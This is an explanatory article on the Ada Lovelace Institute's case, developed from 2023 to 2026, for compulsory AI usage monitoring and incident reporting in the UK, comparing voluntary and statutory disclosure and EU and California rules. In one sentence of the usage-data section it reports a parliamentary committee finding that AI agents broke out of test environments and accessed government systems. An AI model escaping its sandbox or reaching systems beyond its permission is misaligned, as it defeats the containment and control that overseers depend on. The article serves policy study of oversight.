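# The Ada Lovelace Institute's case for compulsory AI monitoring and incident reporting in the UK

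## What the Institute proposed and how its position hardened

The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent British research institute that works on data and artificial intelligence (AI). The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set it up in early 2018 with the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the trade association techUK and several other bodies. Since 2023 the Institute has argued that UK public authorities know too little about how companies build AI systems, who uses them and what harm they do. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) began this work by surveying ways the government could collect the missing information. In later publications, the Institute calls more firmly for laws requiring companies to supply it.

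### The UK in 2023

The UK had no general AI law when the Institute began. In March 2023 the Government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which left AI to existing regulators such as the Financial Conduct Authority and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The Government asked them to apply five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions, but at first they would have no legal obligation to consider them. It also promised central functions to monitor for new risks across the economy, but the first versions were more than a year away and would not amount to a new AI regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) reports that, under this arrangement, recruitment and retail had no regulator with overall responsibility and oversight of education and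 policing was uneven.

Regulators distinguish between checks before and after a product's release. Ex ante ("beforehand") tools include the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Ex post ("afterwards") tools include inspections, audits and incident reports. Post-market monitoring, which the Institute also calls post-deployment monitoring, is an ex post tool that collects information about a product's use and effects after its release. Drug regulators do this because some side effects appear only when large numbers of patients take a medicine.

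Foundation models make both kinds of check harder. A foundation model is an AI model built for many tasks, and other companies build their own products on it. By the spring of 2023 the language-learning company Duolingo, the education charity Khan Academy and Be My Eyes, a service for blind people, had all announced products that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A fault in the model could affect all three products, but each sectoral regulator would see only the product in its own field. If every regulator questioned OpenAI separately, the company would face overlapping and perhaps conflicting demands. The Institute suggested a central body that would gather concerns from the regulators, look for faults that recurred across sectors and deal with the developers directly.

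### The argument of *Keeping an eye on AI*

The Institute begins its argument with the example of inflation, which statisticians calculate from thousands of prices and governments use to set economic policy. Dashboards of COVID-19 cases served a similar purpose in public health. The UK Government had nothing comparable for AI, and the Institute warned that this lack of information could lead to more accidents and then to hasty legislation.

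The comparison is a good argument that regular statistics are worth their cost, but a weaker one that companies must be forced to supply them. Shops display their prices, so a statistician can walk in and write them down, whereas AI companies keep most of the equivalent information to themselves.

GPT-4 was the Institute's example of that secrecy. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI left the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the make-up of its training data and its training method out of the technical report. The Institute conceded in a footnote that a company may have good reasons for withholding such details, since publishing them could help rivals copy a model or spread its capabilities. But it objected to leaving the decision to the company. It argued that an elected government has the legitimacy to decide which information is hazardous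 and which information regulators need. The example is weak evidence for post-market monitoring specifically, because the omitted details all concern how OpenAI built GPT-4, not how people used it or whom it harmed.

Outside organisations had tried to fill the gap, but the Institute listed weaknesses in all seven trackers it examined. The research group Epoch kept a database of more than 500 notable models, but it relied on what developers chose to publish, estimated the rest, and missed unreleased models. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects AI failures from news stories and user submissions, so it probably catches conspicuous failures more often than small, common ones. Some trackers depended on volunteers and had no guarantee of continuing. Policymakers could not rely on benchmarks either, the standard tests on which developers compare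 their models. Benchmarks measure performance on set tasks and show little about how models affect people, and a developer can inflate a score, even by accident, by letting test questions into the training data.

Unlike these trackers, government can legislate, and companies may trust it with commercial secrets. The Institute suggested that ministers could require developers to report standard facts about their models, and cloud companies to obtain documentation from customers who rent computing power for training. For systems above a certain level of risk, it raised the possibility of a statutory duty to disclose, but only "if that information is not forthcoming voluntarily". It also saw limits to what central government should gather itself. The medicines regulator and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, already deal with suppliers of diagnostic tools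 and can better interpret figures about them. The Institute acknowledged, but did not resolve, the problem that companies develop many of the most advanced systems abroad, where UK authorities often have no power to gather information.

The Institute sorted the things government might measure into five categories.

| Category | Examples the Institute gave | When the information mostly arises |
|---|---|---|
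| Inputs | Data, hardware, computing power, energy | Before release |
| Facts about the data and model | Developer's identity and location, number of parameters, architecture, cost | Before release |
| Processes | Benchmark tests, impact assessments, ethics committees | Before release |
| Outputs and outcomes | Number of users, revenue, documented accidents and misuse | After release |
| Externalities (costs that fall on others) | Environmental footprint, loss of privacy, decline in users' skills | Before and after release |

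The 2023 report therefore uses "monitoring" to mean much more than post-market monitoring. Its categories are also difficult to reconcile with the inflation analogy, because energy use, lost skills and accidents have no common unit that would let statisticians average them as they do prices. The Institute did not propose one.

Because the Government's central functions were so far off, the Institute wanted small pilot projects to begin at once. It proposed three:

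- A national public repository of harms and failures. This would extend the AI Incident Database with cases that regulators already receive but do not publish. In support the Institute cited a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 96% agreed that leading developers should report safety incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) to the state.
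- Regular figures on computing power. Officials would combine financial reports, import and export records and information that companies volunteered. The Institute chose computing power because it is easier to track than data or talent and was then a promising sign of a model's capabilities, though it warned that more efficient training could make it a poorer guide.
- Notice of large training runs. The Government "should request to be informed" when an organisation planned one, which would give officials early warning of new capabilities.

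Only the repository is a form of post-market monitoring in the strict sense, and none of the three needed a new law.

The evidence for these proposals was fairly thin. Elliot Jones wrote the report, with substantive contributions from Jenny Brennan, Connor Dunlop and Andrew Strait, and based it on a literature review. The team searched academic databases by keyword, then reviewed works cited in the papers it found. It did not test a monitoring scheme or estimate what a national one would cost. A research programme of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport funded the work through the public funding body UK Research and Innovation, which also supplied the initial hypotheses and specified the outputs. The findings did not represent the department's views.

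The report was also less insistent on compulsion than the Institute's later work might suggest. Its summary allows for "voluntary or statutory sharing of commercially sensitive information". Its closing questions include which statutory powers effective monitoring would need and whether existing powers and voluntary disclosure might be enough.

### From options to demands

The Institute gave a partial answer within weeks. On 18 July 2023 it published a briefing edition of *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) with 18 recommendations, issued in its own name and written throughout as the position of the organisation. Three of them bear directly on what companies must tell the state:

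- Recommendation 7 asked the Government to explore a common set of powers for regulators. These might include greater powers to request information from companies that develop, sell or use AI, and to make them release it more widely where appropriate.
- Recommendation 15 repeated the call for pilots, including the repository of harms and the figures on computing power.
- Recommendation 16 called for mandatory reporting by developers of foundation models that operate in the UK or sell to UK organisations. The reports would include access to training data, the results of in-house audits and information about supply chains.

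Several of the Institute's other recommendations also relate to monitoring and reporting. It proposed an AI ombudsman, whose cases would show regulators what harms people were suffering (Recommendation 4), and a requirement that regulators report to Parliament on their progress (Recommendation 6). It also called for a review of why regulators struggled to enforce existing law on foundation models (Recommendation 14). It asked ministers to reserve parliamentary time because mandatory transparency and new regulatory powers would probably need an Act (Recommendation 13).

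Recommendation 16 went furthest, but even its wording varies in strength. In the summary, the Institute tells the Government to "introduce" mandatory requirements; in the detailed heading, to "begin to introduce" them; and in the text beneath, to "consider introducing" them. The Institute envisaged that reporting would start as voluntary or contractual and become an enforceable legal duty "in time". It had simply requested notice of large training runs in its earlier report, but now included this in the gradual move to compulsory reporting. The items that developers would have to report do not include usage data or incidents.

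To develop these recommendations, the Institute reviewed the literature, held two expert roundtables, ran a nationally representative survey with the Alan Turing Institute and commissioned the law firm AWO to test existing protections against three imagined cases. In a case where an employer used AI to manage workers' shifts, AWO judged it unlikely that the data protection and equality regulators would prevent the harm, partly because they had limited information, powers and resources. This finding supports Recommendation 7 quite directly. Protections were stronger in the mortgage case because the Financial Conduct Authority has strong enforcement powers and concentrates on one sector, which suggests that the need for new powers varies between regulators.

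The Ada Lovelace Institute's language became firmer in December 2023. *Safe before sale* (2023), its discussion paper on what AI oversight could borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommended that regulators "compel" notice of large training runs, whereas in July the Institute had spoken of a request. The paper also called for approval before release, disclosure of incidents and strong powers to investigate. Merlin Stein, a doctoral researcher at the University of Oxford, and Connor Dunlop, who worked for the Institute, wrote the paper and discussed it with Justin Hendrix in the podcast episode *An FDA for AI?*. The Institute published it under its own name, which gives it some institutional weight, but it was written for regulators in any country and was not a programme for UK legislation.

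The Ada Lovelace Institute broke most clearly with voluntary arrangements in *Safety first?*, a blog post of 17 May 2024. By then the Government had created the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, to test advanced models, and leading developers had promised it access before release. According to press reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute cited, three of the four major developers had not provided this for their latest models. The Institute had also spoken to dozens of people who worked on testing AI, many of whom thought that current practice suited companies better than regulators or the public. *Safety first?* called for replacing the voluntary approach with statutory powers for AISI and the regulators to compel access to models, training data and documentation, and to block a release. The post uses "we" for the Institute and sets out its plans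 for the rest of the year, so it can reasonably be read as the organisation's position.

In *Safe beyond sale*, published six weeks later, Stein and Dunlop (2024) applied the same reasoning to the period after release and wrote that governments should compel monitoring and reporting. This is the plainest call for compulsory post-market monitoring in the series, but it is a signed post on the Institute's website that partly summarises Stein's doctoral research. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024), an academic paper from that October, is less closely tied to the Institute, which only Dunlop listed as an affiliation. Up to the end of 2024, the Institute's firmest demands in its own voice concerned access to models and control over their release. The detailed case for compulsory reporting after release came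 mainly from Dunlop and outside co-authors.

Not every publication went further than the one before. In July 2024 the Institute published a study of AI testing, which UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* summarised. In that summary, regulation "could include" powers to scrutinise models and block unsafe ones, which was milder wording than in May.

In a report of 13 July 2026, the Institute called for a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when someone identifies harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). This went further than its request three years earlier for a coordinating body and better-equipped existing regulators. MLex attributes the new demand to the Institute as a whole. As in 2024, the reason was that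 AISI had built up great technical skill but still depended on companies' cooperation. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still had no legal power to make companies share their models. A day later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed statutory access to models and mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps for the UK to close.

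## Usage data and the choice between voluntary and compulsory disclosure

In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop divided the information a government might want about a released AI system into three kinds, the first two of which make up usage data. Model integration and usage information shows which companies build on a foundation model, in which sectors and places, and how heavily they use it. Application usage information shows what people do with the finished products. Impact and incident information covers accidents, near misses and slower effects, such as changes in employment.

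Stein and colleagues kept these categories in their October 2024 paper and added a list of specific figures that governments could request. They also wanted officials to connect the three categories. For example, a thousand complaints about a tool are more worrying if it has ten thousand users than if it has ten million.

### What each party knows

The information is widely scattered. For example, a software firm (the application provider) might build a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs, using a foundation model that a cloud company (the model host) runs on its servers and rents out.

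The host knows that the software firm is a customer and how many requests it sends. The CVs pass through the host's servers, but customers expect confidentiality, so the host may process them only in anonymised form, for safety or commercial reasons. The host does not learn who got the job. The software firm knows which employers bought the tool, what instructions it gives the model and what rankings come back, but little about rival tools. The employer knows whom it interviewed and whether its recruiters follow the rankings, though perhaps not which model produced them. The applicant knows about one rejection, and often does not know that AI was involved.

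Suppose the model gives lower scores to applicants with certain names, a harm that Stein and colleagues mention. A single employer might see a handful of rejections and attribute them to chance. If many employers use tools built on the same model, they will repeatedly reject the same people. Employers' pooled records could reveal the bias, and the host's figures could reveal that the tools shared a model. With no single regulator for recruitment, it is unclear who would combine the two.

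Some supply chains are much shorter. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and provides the application, so it could answer most questions about ChatGPT's usage by itself.

### What officials could ask for

Stein and colleagues called their list preliminary. Several items mention "inference", which means running a finished model to answer a request. Model hosts would usually supply the first three figures below, and application providers the other three.

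| Data point | Purpose | Drawback | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total inference volume | Shows which applications are common or growing, and so where to direct research | Coarse; a survey may be enough | The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million active EU users |
| Inference volume by industry | Reveals over-reliance or market concentration in critical sectors | Could show rivals where the market has gaps | The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI |
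| Inference volume by region | Lets analysts compare AI use with local economic outcomes | Same commercial risk | Governments measure regional differences for digital inclusion strategies |
| Intended task, such as CV screening or therapy | Helps regulators put the commonest uses first | Same commercial risk | The US Food and Drug Administration monitors how patients use drugs |
| Degree of tool use, such as web browsing | Indicates how far a system could act on its own | The particular tools may be proprietary | None; specific to AI |
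| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Supports research on flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy; people who know they are sharing may be untypical | The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) receives anonymised payment data |

The Census Bureau gets its figures by asking businesses that use AI, which suggests that a government can learn a good deal about AI use by sector without the hosts' help. The ONS receives the payment data in aggregated form, which makes it a good precedent for regular totals but a poor one for chat logs. Chat logs may contain medical histories or family quarrels, and removing a person's name does not always hide who wrote them.

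Disclosing data on tool use has no precedent, but tool use has become harder to ignore. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in November 2026 that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. Stein and colleagues also wanted governments to support the monitoring of agents through activity logs, and through identifiers that show people when they are dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable for it.

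The authors did not expect officials to choose the right figures at the first attempt. They described a cycle in which officials request a data point that looks informative, analyse the answers, and then judge how useful it was and what to ask next. In the CV case, officials might first ask hosts for inference volume by industry. If recruitment agencies turned out to be heavy users, officials could then ask application providers how much of that volume was CV screening. After that, they might ask only the largest providers how they check their rankings for bias. If the industry codes proved too broad to pick out recruitment, officials would revise the first request and begin again.

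All this takes staff time, and Stein and colleagues suggested that governments either hire analysts or fund outside researchers. Officials would also learn from early rounds what companies can measure. According to Stein and Dunlop, even developers, hosts and application providers have only partial information.

### How far goodwill goes

The cycle is easier to run without a statute. Officials can change a voluntary request by email, but a legal duty has to specify who must report what, and changing it may require new regulations. Voluntary cooperation can also start sooner. Stein and colleagues accepted that it is lighter and more flexible than compulsion, and they suggested extending AISI's testing agreements with developers so that the companies would also supply data after release. Those agreements have been productive. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities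 through tests before release.

The main weakness of voluntary disclosure is that each company decides whether to take part. Stein and Dunlop wrote that AI companies had declined to commit to sharing information with public bodies and had only partly met civil society's demands for transparency. They added that companies were less open about what happened after release than about how they built their models. Voluntary reporting also biases the figures. If a CV-screening firm that tests carefully for discrimination reports its results while a careless competitor stays silent, as each has good reason to do, officials would think recruitment safer than it is.

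AISI's experience with access to models is further evidence, although it concerns testing and not usage data. The missed promises of 2024 that the Ada Lovelace Institute cited in *Safety first?* also worried MPs at the time, as Computer Weekly reported. A more serious interruption came in September 2026. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI would not receive the two companies' new models, the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing Politico, write that the White House had asked the companies to hold models back until US agencies finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. The companies may have been willing to cooperate throughout, which makes the episode more troubling for the voluntary approach, because another government could still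 suspend AISI's access and AISI had no legal right to it.

Since Stein and Dunlop wrote, one leading developer, Anthropic, has begun to publish regular information about usage through its Economic Index, launched in February 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the index draws on anonymised conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, to infer how people use AI. The UK government planned to use the index under a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, and described the index's data on real-world usage as "unique".

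Anthropic's index weakens one part of the case for compulsion. It shows that a company can produce something close to the "intended task" figures without giving users' conversations to the government, so privacy is a poor reason to publish nothing. But conversations with Claude cannot show how heavily British recruiters rely on other companies' models, and Anthropic chooses what to release and could stop. If Anthropic's data was unique in early 2025, the government evidently had nothing comparable from other companies.

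The UK government has since tried a broader voluntary scheme, the *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), which it says 37 organisations have signed, including BT, HSBC and National Grid. They promise to share aggregated data on their own adoption of AI with the new AI Economics Institute, a research body run jointly by the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They are not expected to share sensitive or proprietary information, and "firms remain in control of what they choose to provide". Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which both host models, have signed, but the agreement covers AI in the signatories' own businesses and does not mention their customers' usage. Its purpose is to understand productivity and the workforce, so it may produce little information about harm. The signatories agreed to review progress after six months, in December 2026.

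OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list. They and Microsoft signed a separate joint statement, which the UK government says commits them to collaborate closely on evidence-based policymaking. The UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026) prospectus, published on the same day as the adoption agreement, lists data on model usage and deployment among the private data that the new body will explore ways to obtain. Officials therefore still regarded the lack of this data as a gap three years after *Keeping an eye on AI*.

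Officials can learn some things from what companies already publish. Whittaker's *How do UK companies report on AI adoption, risks and harms?* describes an AISI-sponsored observatory that tracks AI adoption and risk through the annual reports of UK public companies, concentrating on critical national infrastructure. This partly answers a question Stein and Dunlop asked in 2024, whether governments know if utility companies and courts are using AI. It helps with listed utilities, but courts do not publish company accounts, and an annual report is unlikely to give the volume of use or name every model.

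The newer evidence suggests that voluntary sharing can produce useful information about how businesses adopt AI. But it has not produced comparable figures from all the main hosts, which officials would need to spot heavy reliance on one model.

### Ways to compel disclosure

The mildest form of compulsion is a survey that companies must answer. The Digital Economy Act 2017 allows the ONS to require businesses to submit specific data, and Stein and colleagues suggested it as a framework for AI. A compulsory survey would reduce the bias in voluntary reporting because careless firms would have to reply as well as careful ones. It works better for things companies can count, such as inference volume by industry, than for open-ended questions. Stein and colleagues also cautioned that governments need to know enough to ask for the right information. Governments could start with voluntary questions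 and make the useful ones compulsory, much as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed for foundation model developers in July 2023.

A survey relies on the company's own account. Inspections and audits let an outsider check that account against records, documentation or the system itself. Stein and Dunlop wanted regulators to make AI companies open their systems to external assessors and vetted researchers. Stein and colleagues cited drug safety research as a warning that monitoring can be of low quality when industry pays for it.

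In *Safety first?* the Ada Lovelace Institute gave reasons to inspect products in use as well as models before release. Testers with access to a model could usually only send it prompts, not examine its training data. Small changes to a product after testing could alter its behaviour or override its safety features, so the public might receive a different version from the one tested. A test of GPT-4 also showed very little about whether an application built on it was safe for the people affected.

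The central body that the Institute suggested in 2023 would be particularly well suited to collecting usage data. Only a model's host can break down its total use by industry, so the central body could request the data once and pass the figures for recruitment, for example, to whichever regulator handles discrimination at work. In 2024 the Institute wanted AISI to work with sectoral regulators on testing products in the settings where they are used. It evidently thought this had not happened by July 2026. MLex reports that the Institute then described AISI as disconnected from regulatory action, with a gap between identifying risks and preventing them.

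The dedicated regulator that the Institute proposed in that July report would not necessarily obtain usage data. Testing a model shows what it can do, but not how many recruiters depend on it. A regulator that sets conditions for release could require regular usage reports, but MLex mentions no such condition. On this evidence, the Institute's most forceful proposal would supply only part of the information that *Safe beyond sale* called for.

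Legal powers may also be hard to use against the American and Chinese companies that, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes, develop most of the leading models. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, has noted that geopolitics complicates enforcement. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* suggested making access a condition of operating in the UK, a market of nearly 70 million people. That would give the government some leverage, but a company in September 2026 might have had to choose between a British legal duty and a request from the White House. Usage data seems easier to compel, because many application providers and nearly all the relevant employers are in the UK, and a host's totals for British customers reveal little about what an unreleased model can do.

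### Privacy, secrecy, cost and open models

Stein and Dunlop wrote that government scanning of people's chats limits political freedom, and compared extreme forms of usage monitoring to the much-criticised proposals to scan WhatsApp messages on users' phones. They noted arguments for restricting usage monitoring to businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. Stein and colleagues replied to the concern about surveillance that most of their figures are totals that contain no personal information, and that providers already analyse chats for misuse, largely by automated means. For the logs, they proposed consent, anonymisation and access for as few staff as possible.

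These answers are convincing for totals, provided officials avoid breakdowns so fine that they identify a single company. They are less convincing for chat logs, because in the CV example the employer gives consent as the user, but the personal details belong to the applicant, who may not know the chat exists. A government could drop chat logs from the list and keep most of what it needs to see which sectors rely on which models.

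Disclosure could also expose trade secrets. Hosts keep figures by industry, region or task private because these could show competitors where to expand. Stein and colleagues argued that limited publication might encourage useful competition. They also warned against promising companies full confidentiality, since in other industries this has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. A sensible compromise would be for officials to see the detailed figures and publish broader ones, as statisticians commonly do. Counts of declined requests and of accounts closed for misuse need more care, because a company could improve its record by looking less hard for misuse, and the details could help attackers.

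The cost of collecting usage data is uncertain. In *Safety first?* the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and that regulating AI might cost more because of the skills and computing power it requires. It suggested fees or levies on industry. But that figure is for a whole regulatory system with powers to test and block products. Neither *Safe beyond sale* nor the later paper estimates the cost of usage data alone, which would presumably be much lower, especially if the ONS added questions to its existing surveys.

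Open-weight models are the hardest problem for any scheme that depends on hosts. The developer of such a model releases its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that others can run it themselves. A large company often still does the hosting. Microsoft, for example, offered Mistral Large, from the French developer Mistral, on its own servers. An application provider can also rent servers and host the model itself. In both cases, officials can ask a company for usage data. But Stein and colleagues acknowledged that if firms and individuals run models on their own machines, the hosts are so small and numerous that collecting the data at scale is difficult. The resulting gap in usage data may be growing, since the Committee expects the low cost of Chinese open-weight models to speed their adoption.

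A duty on model hosts would therefore miss a CV-screening tool that runs on the employer's own computers. A binding survey of employers could find it if the employer knew that the tool used AI. Officials would probably also have to ask the software firm which model the tool used.

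## Incident reporting, from the event to the correction

Usage data shows how widely people rely on a tool, and incident reports show where it has gone wrong. A report helps only if someone recognises an event as an incident and tells the right authority in time. The authority must then find the cause and make sure that someone fixes it.

### What counts as an incident

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines one broadly as an event that caused, or could have caused, real-world harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute took a similarly broad approach in *Safe before sale*, which asks developers and the companies that deploy their models to disclose near misses as well as actual harm.

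Near misses can expose a fault before it harms anyone, but an enormous number of AI errors could count as near misses. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), warn that broad or ambiguous reporting duties can discourage companies from taking part or swamp officials with poor reports. They would begin by requiring reports of narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting.

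That is sensible for sudden accidents, but it could miss the kind of harm that worries the Institute. A CV-screening tool that is biased against certain names may never cause an event that anyone would call severe. Officials also have reason not to keep adjusting the definition. The Institute noted in *Keeping an eye on AI* that changes in reporting standards make it harder to compare one year with another.

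### Who reports, to whom and how fast

*Safe before sale* assigns most of the reporting to foundation model developers and the companies downstream of them. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested extending the duty to professionals who use the products, such as doctors and teachers. Model hosts would alert regulators to harmful models they could not take down, and developers and high-risk application providers would give users an easy way to complain. Spreading the duty this widely makes sense when no single party sees the whole supply chain, but the same fault could be reported several times, or not at all if each company assumes another has reported it.

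The reports would go to regulators, and the proposed national repository would pool them. For the deadline, the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data protection law, which gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach. A short deadline helps officials stop ongoing harm, but after three days a company may know little about the cause. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest a brief notice where a full report would interfere with the response, followed by the details once the company has dealt with the event.

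The GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach runs from when the company becomes aware of it, so a company that monitors its systems badly gets more time than one that monitors them well. The Institute listed under-reporting as a weakness of incident schemes and attributed it to fear of penalties or damage to reputation. A company can also lawfully avoid the duty to report by not looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a risk assessment triggers a report, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do it less rigorously or skip it. They recommend minimum requirements, and would let companies anonymise and combine their reports so that finding problems does not put a company at a disadvantage.

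Many countries supplement employers' notifications of workplace injuries with surveys of households and employers, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. These surveys can pick up injuries that nobody reported. A survey of job applicants might similarly pick up unreported problems with CV screening, although many applicants would not know that software had ranked them.

### Ombudsmen and whistleblowers

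Some information will reach the authorities only if it bypasses the company. *Keeping an eye on AI* considers three ways to encourage this.

An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints from the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute gave the example of Sweden's Equality Ombudsman, who in 2018 investigated how a state-owned bank's algorithm calculated credit risk for people over 60. The bank then changed its rules. An AI ombudsman would inform regulators and give people an impartial hearing. But the office might lack the power to enforce its rulings, and existing ombudsmen have had difficulty examining automated decisions. It would also need funding, and the budgets of the main British ombudsman schemes ranged from the low tens of millions of pounds to about £250 million for the Financial Ombudsman Service.

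Whistleblower protection lets employees report wrongdoing with less fear of retaliation. In the UK, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 already covers disclosures about dangers to health and other matters, usually made to an outside body such as the Health and Safety Executive. The Institute thought protected employees could reveal practices that would otherwise stay hidden. It also warned that some reports would be false, that the law does not protect everyone who speaks up, and that a system relying on individual courage will work inconsistently.

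Rewards would also give employees a financial reason to report. A US law on vehicle safety offers whistleblowers up to 30% of the resulting penalties. Rewards might persuade staff who are not especially worried about safety to come forward, and might make AI companies more careful. But investigations can take years to produce a payment, and an employee might delay reporting so that the offence, and with it the fine, would grow. Two British financial regulators said in 2014 that they had found no empirical evidence that incentives increased the number or quality of disclosures.

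An ombudsman seems better than rewards for whistleblowers, at least for everyday harms. A rejected applicant has a grievance but no access to the software, which an ombudsman with the right powers could obtain. Whistleblowers matter more when the harm happens inside a company and there is no outside victim to complain.

### Turning complaints into rates

None of these channels shows how common a harm is. Officials have to link incidents to usage to measure that, and Stein and colleagues include this in the first of their four recommendations to governments.

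In an invented example, two firms sell CV-screening tools, and each receives 40 complaints of unfair rejection in a year. The first firm's tool screened 20,000 applications, so its complaint rate is 0.2%. The second firm's tool screened 2 million, so its rate is 0.002%. An official who saw only the complaint counts would treat the tools as equally worrying, although the first tool's rate is a hundred times higher. If the official had only the usage figures, they would probably investigate the second tool.

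The rates could still mislead, because usage data corrects for how widely a product is used but not for under-reporting. Suppose the first firm tells applicants that software ranked them, and everyone it treats unfairly complains. The second firm doesn't tell its applicants, and only one in a hundred of those treated unfairly complains. The second tool has then treated 4,000 people unfairly, which is 0.2% of 2 million, the same rate as the first.

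In *Safe before sale*, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that application providers tell users and other affected people which foundation model a product runs on. More applicants would then know they had something to complain about, and officials could group complaints by model.

### Investigation and correction

*Safe before sale* proposes that, once a report arrives, regulators should have strong powers to investigate and to make developers and deployers produce evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted the law to compel developers, deployers and hosting platforms to restrict, suspend or retire a model after harm, misuse or a security failure. This would work reasonably well for a model that runs on a company's own servers, but it would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

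The paper took the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its example. Companies must report incidents, failures and adverse effects to a central registry. The FDA can inspect their data and systems at will and impose substantial fines. Stein and colleagues describe how the agency also combines doctors' individual observations with figures for the whole population. It can respond by adding a warning label or, in extreme cases, taking a drug off the market.

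The Ada Lovelace Institute, which drew on interviews with 20 experts and a literature review, acknowledged limits to the comparison with the FDA. The FDA mostly judges whether a product is safe and effective for a narrow purpose, while a foundation model has many purposes. Compliance is expensive, which may favour large companies, and the agency sometimes depends on expertise from the industry it regulates. Another difference is that a drug's formula stays the same, while a developer can alter a model after release, so last year's reports may not describe the current model.

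The most useful evidence comes from health care and transport. Stein and colleagues cite reviews which found that incident reporting in health care works best when it leads to standardised corrective actions. The reviews also found that accident investigation by transport safety boards has sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. Both findings suggest that collecting reports is not enough. They apply only partly to AI, which has few standard corrections. Rich countries may also have safer transport for other reasons.

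Surveys of people who work on AI offer plenty of direct support for incident reporting, but this is weaker evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* cited a survey of 152 people who audit algorithms or do closely related work. Respondents ranked systematic reporting of harms third among 13 priorities for regulators. In the survey of 51 experts, almost all backed reporting to the state. They included staff of the companies that would have to report, which makes the proposal look more practical. But both surveys measured opinion, not whether reporting reduces harm.

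### A British proposal that starts with the state

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made a more modest proposal in 2024. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, argued that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lacked a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 since 2014, and the author expected that British regulators would miss many of the new harms from advanced models. Shaffer Shane recommended three immediate steps:

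- The government would report incidents in its own use of AI, for example by extending the standard under which public bodies already publish details of their algorithms.
- The department would ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps were.
- It would build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

The government could take all three without requiring companies to disclose anything. Starting with public services also makes sense because an error there can wrongly stop someone's benefits, and ministers need no new power to find out about it. However, the first step covers only the state's own systems. The proposals in *Safe before sale* cover developers but would require new legislation.

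Stein and colleagues described a route between the two. Officials would first gather evidence of harm from public sources, which is cheap, and could then set up an ombudsman, require reports of major incidents and pool regulators' records. At each stage they would learn which incidents they were still missing.

### The rules in the EU and California

The EU and California already require some incident reporting. The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for general-purpose models (its term for foundation models) and for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education and essential services. California's law, SB 53, covers only developers of very large models.

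| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Since 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities, or the AI Office for some providers | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the widest disruption | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
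| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Since 1 January 2026 |

An EU amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the core rules for high-risk AI systems, along with the duty to report incidents. According to the *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, the duty will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as CV-screening tools, and from August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

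Article 72, the Act's version of post-market monitoring, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use. It depends on the same postponed classification. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

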